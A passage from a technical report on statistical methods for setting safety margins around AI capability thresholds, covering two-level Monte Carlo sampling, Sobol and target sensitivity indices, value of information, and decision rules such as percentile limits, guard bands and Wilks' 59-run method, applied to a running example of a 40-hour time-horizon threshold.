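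Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the tools they recommend adapting to AI risk. The choice of copula matters most in the tail. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, if one input is in its top 1%, the other has about a 13% chance of being in its top 1% too, and this chance falls towards zero for more extreme values. Under a t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance levels off at about 25%. If a single mistake could make every input much worse than expected, the Gaussian copula will understate the danger. Modelling that mistake as a shared factor would probably be easier to explain to decision-makers than a copula.

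### Two loops for chance and ignorance

The uncertainty in the running example is almost all epistemic, so one loop is enough. If the output is a quantity of harm, chance also adds uncertainty, and mixing the two kinds in one loop can hide something important.

Suppose twenty criminal groups a year each use a model in one attempt on a well-defended system. Each attempt has the same unknown chance of success. Experts estimate it at 30%, with a 90% interval from 15% to 50%, and the analyst uses the beta distribution that the previous section fitted to those figures. The developer wants to know the probability of ten or more successful attacks in a year.

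In *two-level sampling*, the outer loop draws the epistemic inputs, and the inner loop holds them fixed while it simulates chance. Here the outer loop draws a success probability, say 22%. The inner loop then simulates thousands of years with twenty attempts each at that probability and records how often each number of successes occurs. This gives one curve showing the probability of at least 1 success, at least 2, at least 3, and so on. The outer loop then draws another success probability, and the inner loop produces another curve. With 1,000 outer draws and 10,000 simulated years for each, the inner model runs ten million times and produces 1,000 curves.

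The table shows three points on some of these curves, together with the single curve that comes from averaging them all:

| True success probability | 5 or more successes | 10 or more | 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17% | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| 30% | 76% | 5% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 99% | 59% | 2% |
| Average over all curves | 69% | 13% | 0.4% |

A one-loop simulation would have given only the bottom row. A decision-maker who saw "13%" might picture a bad year about once every eight years. The family of curves shows that bad years are either very rare or fairly common, and that nobody yet knows which. This affects the decision in at least two ways. First, a better study of the success probability could settle much of the question. If the success probability were known to be 36%, the chance of a bad year would also be about 13%, but no study would reduce it. Second, bad years would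 tend to come together. If years were independent, the chance of two bad ones in a row would be just under 2% (13% squared). It is actually about 5%, because a bad first year is evidence that the success probability is high.

Which loop an input belongs in can be a matter of judgement. PNNL, a US national laboratory, used the two-loop method on a model of cracking welds to test whether labelling an uncertainty epistemic or aleatory matters. In the hacking example, the label affects the spread but not the average. If the analyst decided that attackers' success rates vary randomly from year to year and moved the draw into the inner loop, every curve would be the same and the 13% would not change. But if the rate was in fact fixed and merely unknown, the developer would wrongly conclude that further study was pointless.

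University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* adds that the results also depend on how well the equations represent reality. Neither loop accounts for this, because every run uses the same equations.

The outer loop is also useful for capability predictions when experts hold incompatible views. In the running example, a mixture of the forecasts from the two experts who expected doubling times of about 3 and about 6 months gives an exceedance probability of 4.4%. Running the simulation separately for each expert gives 7.8% for the first and 1.0% for the second. The combined figure would pass a 5% limit, even though the first expert's forecast implies a probability well above it.

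If a developer can't defend any distribution for an input, it can step through a plausible range in the outer loop and report the lowest and highest results. For example, if it can say only that the elicitation factor's median is between 1.2 and 2, with the same spread around it as before, the exceedance probability is between 1.3% and 17%. That range is uncomfortably wide for a release decision, but the 3.7% figure depended on the assumption that the median is 1.4.

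## Finding which inputs drive the result

The running example gave a 3.7% chance that the horizon passes 40 hours by the next test. To reduce that uncertainty, the developer could pay for a longer test, more elicitation work or a better forecast of growth. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the output, which helps the developer choose between these options.

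### Changing one input at a time

The cheapest method needs only two runs of the model per input, plus one for the starting point. The analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one of them to the low and high ends of its range, records the output, and puts it back before moving the next. A *tornado chart* shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. In the running example the central values give 19 hours, and moving each input across its 95% interval gives these bars:

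| Input moved | Horizon at the next test | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon, H0 | 10 to 38 hours | 2.0 doublings |
| Elicitation factor, G | 14 to 27 hours | 1.0 doubling |
| Doubling time, D | 16 to 24 hours | 0.6 doublings |

The chart puts the inputs in the right order, but no bar reaches 40 hours. A developer that looked only at this chart might conclude that its model will stay below the threshold, because the chart leaves out cases where two or three inputs are moderately bad at once.

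The gap grows as inputs are added. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible combinations of inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and all the points it reaches lie inside a ball that touches the cube's faces. The ball fills about half the cube with three inputs but only 0.25% with ten. They consider the method perfunctory unless the analyst has shown that the model is linear.

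It can also miss an input's effect completely. Suppose a developer tested a model with a small token budget and no tool for keeping notes, and attackers might have a larger budget, the tool, or both. More tokens alone don't help, because the model loses track of long tasks. Notes alone don't help either, because the run ends too soon. Together they quadruple the time horizon:

| Larger budget | Notes tool | Extra doublings |
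|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |

Changing either input alone from its value in the developer's own test has no effect, so both bars have zero length. But if each input has an independent 50% chance of being available to attackers, the horizon has a 25% chance of being four times what the test showed. This is an *interaction*, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

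### Rank correlation from the existing draws

A developer that has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can get a better ranking without running the model again. It replaces each value of an input by its rank among the draws, does the same for the output, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. In the running example this is about 0.86 for the measured horizon, 0.41 for the elicitation factor and −0.25 for the doubling time. (The last is negative because a longer doubling time means slower growth.)

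Rank correlation, unlike the tornado chart, uses draws in which all the inputs vary together. In the example with tokens and notes, each input has a rank correlation of 0.58 with the output, so both look relevant. But the correlations don't show that each input affects the output only in combination with the other.

A common variant, the *partial* rank correlation coefficient, first removes the effect of the other inputs by linear regression on the ranks. It is easy to misread because it reflects how consistently the output moves with an input once the others are accounted for, and an input can score high even if it hardly moves the output. In the running example, the three coefficients are about 0.97, 0.90 and −0.78, so the doubling time looks almost as important as the measured horizon.

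Both versions require the output to keep rising, or keep falling, as the input rises. An input that raises the output at both ends of its range could have zero correlation with the output. *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, which applies the partial version to an epidemic model, adds that the inputs should have little or no correlation with each other.

### Sobol indices

*Sobol indices* don't need the output to move in one direction, and they can detect interactions. The *first-order index* of an input X_i is

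S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_i] is the average output for a given value of X_i, with the other inputs still varying. If that average changes a lot as X_i changes, the index is high. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X_i.

The *total index* includes the interactions:

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

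The total index of an input X_i is the share of the result's variance that would remain, on average, if every input except X_i were known. Inputs with a high first-order index are good candidates for further research, and those with a total index near zero can be fixed at their central values with little effect on the variance.

In the example with tokens and notes, the extra doublings have a variance of 0.75. Learning that attackers have the larger budget raises the average from 0.5 doublings to 1, and learning that they don't lowers it to 0. The variance of those two averages is 0.25, so the budget's first-order index is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The notes tool has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs, which counts towards both total indices, so each is two thirds.

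First-order indices alone can badly understate an input's influence. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) analysed a simple model of a population that grows towards a limit. The growth rate had a first-order index of 3% but a total index of 76%, because it affected the result almost entirely through its interaction with the initial population, which accounted for about 67% of the variance.

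The usual way to estimate both indices is a sampling scheme due to the statistician Andrea Saltelli. It works like this:

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, P and Q, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input, make a hybrid table by copying P and replacing that input's column with the one from Q.
3. Run the model on every row of every table. With k inputs this takes N(k + 2) runs.
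4. To estimate the total index, compare P with the hybrid row by row. The two differ only in one input, so half of the average squared difference in output, divided by Var(Y), is T_i.
5. To estimate the first-order index, compare Q with the hybrid, which have only that input in common. Multiply the output from Q by the difference between the hybrid's output and P's, average over the rows, and divide by Var(Y).

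The two draws worked through earlier can serve as one row of each table. The row in P has log2 H0 = 3.4, log2 G = 0.3 and D = 3.5 months, which gives 4.56. Replacing its log2 H0 with the value from Q's row, 4.1, gives 5.26. The difference is 0.70, and half its square is 0.245. Over many rows, the average of this half-square approaches 0.26, which is 75% of the total variance of 0.346.

With three inputs and 10,000 rows, the scheme takes 50,000 runs. These take little time for the running example but a long time for a slow simulation. The estimates are also noisy. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) warns that an estimated total index can come out below the first-order one, which is impossible for the true values. Puy and colleagues suggest calculating the indices of a dummy input that has no effect on the model. If a real input's index is no higher than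 the dummy's, its effect can't be distinguished from noise.

In the running example, the measured horizon accounts for 75% of the variance in the log horizon, elicitation for 18% and growth for 7%. The first-order and total indices are equal because the log horizon is a sum, so the inputs don't interact. The tornado chart gives the same shares here if the length of each bar is squared and divided by the sum of the squares. The horizon in hours is a product, so its first-order indices are 73%, 17% and 7%, and interactions account for the other 3%.

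Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. If log2 H0 and log2 G have a correlation of 0.5, as they might after a rushed evaluation, the first-order indices become 85%, 54% and 5%. They add up to 144% because learning one correlated input also reveals something about the other. *Shapley effects* avoid this double counting by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs. They always add up to 100%, and here they are 63%, 32% and 5%.

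### A small share of the variance can be a large share of the margin

The developer cannot ignore growth, even though it comes last in the variance ranking. Variance only measures how far growth might differ from its expected value, and expected growth alone moves the model about 0.77 doublings closer to the threshold.

The effect is clear from the action line, which for a 5% limit is the measured horizon at which the exceedance probability reaches 5%. In the running example it is about 8.5 hours, or 2.23 doublings below the threshold. Of those, 1.27 cover the expected elicitation gap and growth, and the other 0.97 cover uncertainty. The table splits the 0.97 in proportion to each input's share of the variance (figures are rounded):

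| Input | Share of variance | Expected shift, in doublings | Allowance for uncertainty | Total contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 75% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Elicitation | 18% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Growth | 7% | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Growth is now the largest contributor. Knowing its exact size would raise the developer's action line only from 8.5 to about 8.7 hours, but leaving growth out would put the line at about 14.8 hours, which is far too high.

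The rankings include only uncertain inputs, so they leave out the testing interval, which the developer chooses. But testing every month instead of every three months would raise the action line to about 12.4 hours, more than any amount of research into the doubling time could. It therefore helps to vary the developer's own choices in the sensitivity analysis, along with the uncertain inputs.

### Indices for the exceedance probability

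Variance also counts deviations below the centre of the output distribution as much as those above it. A draw of 9 hours and one of 40 are about equally far from the centre on the log scale, but only the second matters for safety. Engineers who study rare failures use *target* indices instead. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that these are ordinary Sobol indices of an output that is 1 if a draw exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

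For the running example they are roughly:

| Input | Share of variance of log2 H | First-order target index | Total target index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 75% | 38% | 93% |
| Elicitation | 18% | 4% | 52% |
| Growth | 7% | 2% | 35% |

The first-order indices add up to only 44%, even though the model has no interactions on the log scale. A single input rarely pushes the horizon past 40 hours by itself. In the draws that exceed the threshold, the typical H0 is about 16 hours instead of 8, G is about 1.7 instead of 1.4, and the doubling time is about 3.5 months instead of 4. Whether a slightly fast doubling time causes an exceedance depends on H0 and G. The doubling time's total index is 35%, which is a good reason not to fix it at 4 months. Fixing it would lower the exceedance probability from 3.7% to 3.0%.

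In one published forecast, an input's total index is much larger than its first-order index. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself with no growth in computing power or human staff. This happens in 49% of the 200,000 draws, though Tadepalli stresses that the figure isn't a real-world probability. The output is yes or no, so the sensitivity indices are target indices. The rate at which AI gets cheaper to run for a given task has a first-order index of 45%. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, so by the definition above, the total index of that rate must be 76%.

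Tadepalli concludes that measuring this rate better is the most valuable step towards an answer. The growth of time horizons has an index of about zero because its plausible values lie in a narrow range and most of them are fast enough. As with growth in the running example, a low index means that learning the exact value would barely reduce the uncertainty in the result. The result still depends on horizon growth, because Tadepalli's model requires AI capabilities to keep improving.

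Target indices get noisy when exceedances are rare. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) found that simple estimators need a large Monte Carlo sample as the probability falls, which rules them out for slow models. A cheaper approach uses only the draws that exceeded the threshold, of which there are about 370 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule,

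P(Y > T | x) = P(Y > T) × (density of x among the exceeding draws) / (density of x among all draws)

Values of H0 near 16 hours are about 11.4 times as common among the exceeding draws as among all draws. If the true horizon today is 16 hours, the exceedance probability is therefore about 11.4 × 3.7%, or 42%. The analyst can repeat this across an input's range to get a curve, then use the curve to calculate the input's first-order target index. In *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021), 100 exceeding draws were enough for a related calculation on a four-input example, although the estimate for the least important input varied by about a fifth from one attempt to the next.

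### Choosing which evidence to buy

A developer can know which input matters most without knowing how much to spend on studying it. Evidence is useful only if it might change what the developer does, so Straub and his co-authors recommend measuring sensitivity by the *value of information*. For an input X_i, this is how much the loss would fall, on average, if the developer learned X_i exactly before deciding.

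Take the earlier 5% limit, where missing a dangerous model costs 19 times as much as restricting a harmless one (L = 19C). At 3.7%, the developer doesn't act. If it then learned that the true horizon today was 16 hours, the probability would jump to 42% and it would act. This would save 42% of L, less 58% of C, or about 7.4C. If it learned that the true horizon was 8 hours, it would carry on as before and the information would have saved nothing. Averaging over all possible values of H0 gives a value of about 0.53C. The same calculation for other evidence gives:

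| Evidence | Action line | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 hours | – |
| Halve the measurement error | 10.7 hours | 0.44C |
| Remove all uncertainty about elicitation | 9.1 hours | 0.19C |
| Remove all uncertainty about growth | 8.7 hours | 0.11C |

If needlessly restricting a model costs $10 million, halving the measurement error is worth up to $4.4 million, while a perfect forecast of the doubling time is worth only $1.1 million. Halving the error would take about four times as many independent task families. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on designing research studies, picks the sample size for which the value of the data most exceeds the cost of collecting it. It also notes that no real study can be worth more than perfect information. Halving the measurement error already provides more than four fifths of the value of removing it, so the developer should probably stop there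 or earlier.

A better test will also produce a new estimate, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that this estimate would put the exceedance probability above 5%, so that the developer would have to act after all. The developer should expect this possibility, since a test that could never change the decision would have no value.

Elicitation work has a similar effect. If the testers find and close the whole gap, the margin no longer needs an elicitation factor and the action line rises to about 12.8 hours, but the measured horizon should also rise, from 8 hours to about 11. A developer that moved its action line without retesting would be treating the gap as closed when it wasn't.

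Ranking inputs by the value of information matches ranking them by variance only in special cases, such as when the loss grows with the square of the error, so that guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low. That is a poor description of a safety threshold. In an engineering example from the 2021 paper, the probability of failure was 0.7%, and one input accounted for 7% of the variance. That input had 10% of the combined information value of all the inputs when the rule was to act at 1%, but only 0.5% when the rule was to act at 0.1%, because 0.7% was already so far above the limit that learning the input's value would almost never change the decision. A developer close to its action line therefore has more reason to gather evidence about minor inputs than one far from it.

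Research can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) works through the choice of a system that protects against an uncertain future load. Knowing the largest load in advance would be worth €1.88 million, while removing all of the engineers' ignorance about the system would be worth €0.92 million. The largest load is a matter of chance, so the €1.88 million figure should not guide the research budget. Sometimes no input stands out as the one to study first. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), all four risk factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

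Some of the measurement error costs less to reduce than the rest. The running example treats it all as sampling error, but some of it comes from the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in how the organisation fitted its success curves. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A bootstrap repeats such a mistake in every resample, so the error bars don't reflect it. A third of a doubling is smaller than the example's current standard deviation of 0.51, but larger than the 0.255 that would remain after halving it. Before paying for four times as many task families, the developer should pay someone else a much smaller sum to reanalyse the existing results.

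## Turning the output distribution into a margin

To decide whether to act on a new test score, a developer needs a *decision rule* as well as a distribution of possible horizons. The rule sets in advance how to account for uncertainty when comparing a measurement with a limit. The sensitivity analysis used one such rule, the percentile rule, to get its action line of 8.5 hours. Other rules applied to the same inputs give lines from under 7 hours to almost 20.

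### The percentile rule

Under the percentile rule, the action line is the highest measured value whose predicted 95th percentile stays at or below the threshold, which caps the probability of exceeding the threshold at 5%. Testing laboratories use similar rules to decide whether a product meets its specification. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's national accreditation body, includes examples in which a laboratory accepts an item only if the probability of accepting it wrongly is within a set limit.

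To derive the line for the running example, let M be the measured horizon and write the prediction as

log2 H = log2 M + S, where S = e + log2 G + t/D

Here e is the measurement error, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.51, and the other two terms are the same as before. S is the number of doublings between what the developer measured and what the model will be able to do by the next test. Its distribution doesn't depend on M, so a single simulation gives its 95th percentile, which is 2.23. The 95th percentile of log2 H is therefore log2 M + 2.23, and it equals log2 40 when

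log2 A = 5.32 − 2.23 = 3.09

That is about 8.5 hours, so the margin is a factor of 4.7.

As in the sensitivity analysis, 1.27 of the 2.23 doublings cover the expected shift from the elicitation gap and growth, and the other 0.97 cover uncertainty (figures are rounded). In hours, the expected shift is a factor of 2.4 and the allowance for uncertainty is a factor of just under 2. People who think of a margin as an error bar tend to leave out the expected shift, which is the larger part.

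When the uncertainty depends on the measured value, as it does for a benchmark percentage, the developer has to run simulations for several measured values to find the one that gives 5%. In the running example, 8 hours gives 3.7%, 8.5 hours gives 5.0% and 9 hours gives 6.6%.

The 8.5-hour action line also depends on safeguards being ready on the day the developer decides to use them. If they take two months to put in place, a model that barely passes today's test could go five months without them, three until the next test and two during installation. Setting t to 5 months lowers the action line to about 5.7 hours. A developer can avoid most of this reduction by preparing the safeguards in advance.

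### Guard bands

Measurement laboratories call the margin a *guard band*. The standard guidance comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), in *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*. It sets the width of the band as

w = T − A = r × 2u

where u is the standard deviation of the measurement and r is a multiplier, commonly 1. With r = 1 and a normal distribution, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

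Using only the measurement error, 0.51, as u makes the margin too small. It gives a guard band of 1.02 doublings and an action line of 19.7 hours, but a model measured at 19.7 hours has a 66% chance of exceeding 40 hours by the next test. The 2.3% holds only if the measurement has already been corrected for known systematic errors. A capability test has a large one, because it misses whatever the testers failed to elicit. Growth after the test also puts the model's capability above the measured value.

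If the developer subtracts the expected shift of 1.27 doublings and uses the standard deviation of the whole prediction, 0.59 doublings, the line is 7.4 hours and the exceedance probability is indeed 2.3%. With r = 0.82 instead of 1, this corrected guard band gives the same line as the percentile rule at 95%.

JCGM also describes a rule with no guard band, called *simple acceptance* or *shared risk*. An item passes if its measured value is within the limit, so near the limit the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. The risk is much higher in the running example, where a model measured just below 40 hours would have a 98% chance of being over the threshold by the next test.

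### Fifty-nine runs

Nuclear engineers developed their rule for predictive models that are slow to run. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes one criterion for an accident in which a reactor loses its coolant, which is that the fuel's metal cladding must not exceed 1200 °C, with a probability of at least 95%. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, full Monte Carlo simulation has, at least historically, required too many runs to be practical with the complex codes that model these accidents.

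Many analysts instead use a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run the model N times with random inputs and keep only the highest output. That output falls below the true 95th percentile only if all N runs do, so the probability that it is above the 95th percentile is

β = 1 − 0.95^N

With 59 runs, β is just over 95%, which is why the method is called "95/95". If the highest of the 59 outputs is below the limit, the analyst can be 95% confident that the 95th percentile is too. The method works for any continuous output distribution. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

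In the running example, a developer using this rule would act if any of 59 simulated horizons exceeded 40 hours. When the measured horizon is 8 hours, each simulated horizon has a 3.7% chance of exceeding 40 hours, so the chance that none does is 0.963^59, or about 11%. The developer would therefore act about 89% of the time, even though the distribution's 95th percentile, 38 hours, is below the threshold.

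The failures come from estimating a percentile with so few runs. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, drew 59 runs from a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got an estimate of 2.313, about 41% too high. In the running example, the rule typically gives an action line of about 6.6 hours, but the line varies with the random draws and would lie between 4.6 and 8.5 hours nine times out of ten.

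Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object to this randomness. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values each from a distribution with a 95th percentile of 27.7, and the highest value in a sample ranged from 22.6 to 132. The same analysis could pass one day and fail the next because of the random numbers alone, and a less scrupulous analyst could repeat the simulation until it passed. If the true exceedance probability is 6%, just over the limit, a single set of 59 runs has a 2.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten sets passes is 23%.

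They recommend a *sign test*, which counts how many runs fall below the limit. With 200 runs, for example, at least 195 must fall below it, and the running example would pass about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 runs, the test allows about 460 runs over the limit. The example produces about 370, so it would pass almost every time. A developer whose model runs in a fraction of a second doesn't need the 59-run rule. The second 95% in 95/95 covers only the error from using few runs, so 95/95 is not twice as cautious as a plain 95%.

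### Weighing the costs

The first three rules take the tolerated probability as given. The cost rule from the introduction sets it to C/(C + L), where C is the loss from restricting a harmless model and L is the loss from missing a dangerous one. The developer acts when the exceedance probability is above this value.

If L is 50 times C, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%, and the action line is 7.2 hours. Nobody will know L to within a factor of two, but the line isn't very sensitive to it. Raising L tenfold, to 500 times C, lowers the line by about half a doubling, to 5.1 hours. Two people who disagree widely about how large the loss from a catastrophe would be may therefore still agree on roughly when to act.

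The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the safeguards would prevent only half of it, the developer should replace L with L/2. If L is 50C, this raises the limit to 1/26 and the line to 8.1 hours. Weaker safeguards therefore lead to later action, because measures that prevent less harm are harder to justify. The developer should respond by looking for better safeguards rather than waiting longer to use poor ones.

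The rule also works in reverse, from a chosen line to the judgment it implies. A developer that acts at 8.5 hours is implicitly treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If its managers think the ratio should be much higher, they should lower the line.

### A fixed factor of effective compute

A buffer in effective compute, like Anthropic's old factor of six, is the simplest rule of all. If the horizon grows with effective compute to the power γ, a buffer of k gives

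A = T / k^γ

With k = 6 and Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.45, the action line is 17.9 hours. The exceedance probability at that line is 57%, because the buffer covers 1.16 doublings of the horizon, which is less than the expected shift alone. Under the cost rule, a developer that acted at that line would be treating a missed danger as less serious than a false alarm.

The buffer would have to be a factor of about 31 to match the percentile rule. That figure depends heavily on the elasticity γ. It would be 13 if γ were 0.6 and about 175 if γ were 0.3.

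The one advantage of a fixed factor is that a developer can plan around it before training starts, when there are no scores yet. But the factor stays the same however carefully the developer tests, so the developer gains nothing from testing well. Under the percentile rule, better evidence raises the line.

This table compares the rules for the running example:

| Rule | Action line | Exceedance probability at the line |
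|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile at or below T | 8.5 hours | 5% |
| Guard band of 2u, measurement error only | 19.7 hours | 66% |
| Guard band of 2u after correcting for the expected shift | 7.4 hours | 2.3% |
| Highest of 59 runs below T | typically 6.6 hours | typically 1.2% |
| Cost rule with L = 50C | 7.2 hours | 2% |
| Six-fold buffer in effective compute | 17.9 hours | 57% |

The two rules that leave out part of the expected shift give margins far from those of the other four, which differ mainly in how much risk they allow. Including elicitation and growth therefore matters more than which of these four the developer picks. The percentile rule is probably the best default because it is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe, though the cost rule is a useful check on the percentage.

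### How far the line moves

The 8.5 hours depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently:

| Change to the running example | Action line |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 hours |
| 99% confidence instead of 95% | 6.4 hours |
| Uncertain threshold (standard deviation of log2 T is 0.5) | 6.9 hours |
| Six months between tests instead of three | 4.6 hours |
| All three | 2.6 hours |

A developer that made all three cautious changes together would have had to treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as if its horizon were 40 hours rather than 2 hours 42 minutes.

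Uncertainty about the threshold T widens the margin, just as uncertainty about the measurement does. The developer now limits the probability that log2 M + S is above an uncertain log2 T. If log2 T has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for T runs from about 20 to 79 hours. The total standard deviation then rises from 0.59 to 0.77, and the allowance for uncertainty rises from 0.97 to 1.27 doublings. If the experts could place T only to within a factor of four either way, the line would be at about 4.4 hours.

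With a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold accounts for 42% of the variance, almost as much as the measured horizon. The sensitivity analysis held the threshold T fixed at 40 hours, so it couldn't have shown this. Knowing the threshold exactly would raise the action line from 6.9 to 8.5 hours, far more than a perfect forecast of the doubling time would.

Whether to treat T as uncertain depends on how the experts arrived at the 40 hours. If it is their central estimate of where the danger begins, the calculation should include its uncertainty. If they thought the danger probably begins at around 80 hours and chose 40 to be safe, the threshold already contains an allowance, and adding another would count the same uncertainty twice. Readers can't tell which happened from the final number alone, so the developer should also publish the central estimate and the range.

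### Testing more often, or testing better

A developer that wants a higher action line can test more often. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about when this helps. They place a model's danger and the tests for it on a single scale. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it is never too high and usually somewhat too low. The *test sensitivity* k measures how densely good tests cover the scale. If k is constant and the true danger is a distance d above some line, the probability that the tests have detected the crossing is

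1 − exp(−k × d)

On average, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/k.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the line is at 5, and danger rises by 1 in each period. The more sensitive of two sets of tests detects the crossing after half a period on average, and a set with a quarter of its sensitivity takes 1.5 periods. They then suppose that nobody has built good tests for levels above 6, which gives the more sensitive set about a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether and the weaker set about a 40% chance. A lower line gives the tests more chances to detect the crossing. By the same formula, moving the line from 5 to 4 would cut the 40% to about 25%.

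To turn this into a margin, suppose capability grows by g a month and the developer tests every t months. In the worst case the model reaches T just before a test, so the last chance to catch it came when it was g × t below T. For a 95% chance that this test put the model over the action line, the margin has to be

m = g × t + 3/k

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The first term covers growth between tests and shrinks if the developer tests more often. The second covers the weakness of the tests. More frequent testing doesn't reduce the second term, because Bova and colleagues assume that repeating a test gives the same result until the model improves enough to change it.

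In the running example g is 0.25 doublings a month. The expected elicitation gap is half a doubling, which matches k = 2, since 1/k is then 0.5. The table compares the resulting action lines with those from the simulation, and adds a column for tests half as sensitive:

| Interval between tests | Simulation | Formula, k = 2 | Formula, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.4 hours | 11.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
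| 3 months | 8.5 hours | 8.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 6 months | 4.6 hours | 5.0 hours | 1.8 hours |

Halving the sensitivity loses a doubling and a half, while moving from quarterly to monthly tests gains only half a doubling. Bova and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrative and consider sensitivities difficult to infer from real evaluations. The comparison is still useful because developers with limited staff often have to choose between frequent tests and thorough ones.

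The simulation can show how much thoroughness a developer could give up in exchange for more frequent tests. With quarterly tests, a model at the action line has a true horizon of about 12 hours, including the expected elicitation gap. Equally thorough monthly tests would let the developer wait until about 17.5 hours. That advantage disappears if the monthly tests are so rushed that the standard deviation of log2 G triples, from 0.25 to about 0.74. This is quite possible, since AISI found a sevenfold difference between a small token budget and a large one. One compromise is to run quick tests monthly to catch sudden jumps and a thorough test each quarter to set the estimate.

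A lower action line also requires tests that work at that level. Bova and colleagues found that evaluators who test only for dangers well beyond the threshold may not notice it has been crossed until much later. They recommend splitting the testing budget between dangers near the current frontier and more severe ones. In the running example, that means including many tasks between about 5 and 40 hours long, not just tasks near 40 hours.

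### Who should choose the confidence level

JCGM can't specify what percentage to use, and describes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions". A ball-bearing manufacturer can reasonably make that decision because its customers can buy from another company. But people harmed by a dangerous model may never have been its developer's customers, so Koessler and colleagues' argument for letting regulators define acceptable risk also applies to choosing the percentage.

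A regulator also sees the risk across the whole industry, which a single developer might not consider when accepting a 5% chance. Suppose ten developers each test four times a year, and every model passes just below its action line. If each pass has a 5% chance of being followed by a crossing before the next test, the regulator should expect two crossings a year from the 40 passes. In practice most models won't be that close to the line, so two is an upper limit on the expected number.

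Other fields usually demand much smaller probabilities of failure. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects examples such as the US target of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core. Those are probabilities of an accident, though, and a model can exceed a capability threshold without causing one. Suppose each unprotected crossing had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe before the next test. With four tests a year and a 5% limit, the yearly risk would be at most one in 5,000. To meet the reactor target, the regulator would have to halve the limit to 2.5%, which would put the action line at about 7.5 hours. The one in 1,000 is invented, and the yearly risk changes in proportion to it.

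Action lines set at stricter percentages also depend more on the tail of the distribution. If there is a 5% chance that the testers missed a technique worth a factor of four, the 95% line falls from 8.5 hours to 6.2, but the 99% line falls from 6.4 hours to 3.0. The 99% line therefore depends mostly on a judgement about that one possibility. Zamalloa-Chion worries about regulation that calls for "fake low probabilities", and requiring 99.99% confidence in a capability forecast would probably produce them.

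A regulator that sets only the confidence level has limited control over the margin. If it requires 99% and the developer responds by reporting a total standard deviation of 0.42 doublings instead of 0.59, the action line returns to 8.5 hours. The developer would only need to be slightly more optimistic about each input, and an outsider would find it hard to prove any of those estimates wrong. It would be better for the regulator to choose the confidence level and for someone independent of the developer to review the distributions. The developer should also commit to both before it sees the test result.

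A regulator that wants to penalise a developer faces the opposite burden of proof. JCGM gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was over a limit of 100 km/h. Given their radar's error, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above. A regulator that had to be 95% sure a model would exceed the 40-hour threshold before the next test would need a measurement of at least about 32.5 hours. For measurements between 8.5 and 32.5 hours, the developer can't show that the model will stay below the threshold and the regulator can't show that it won't. If the law doesn't say who has the burden of proof, most disputes will be about models in that range.

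### Alarms that come too early

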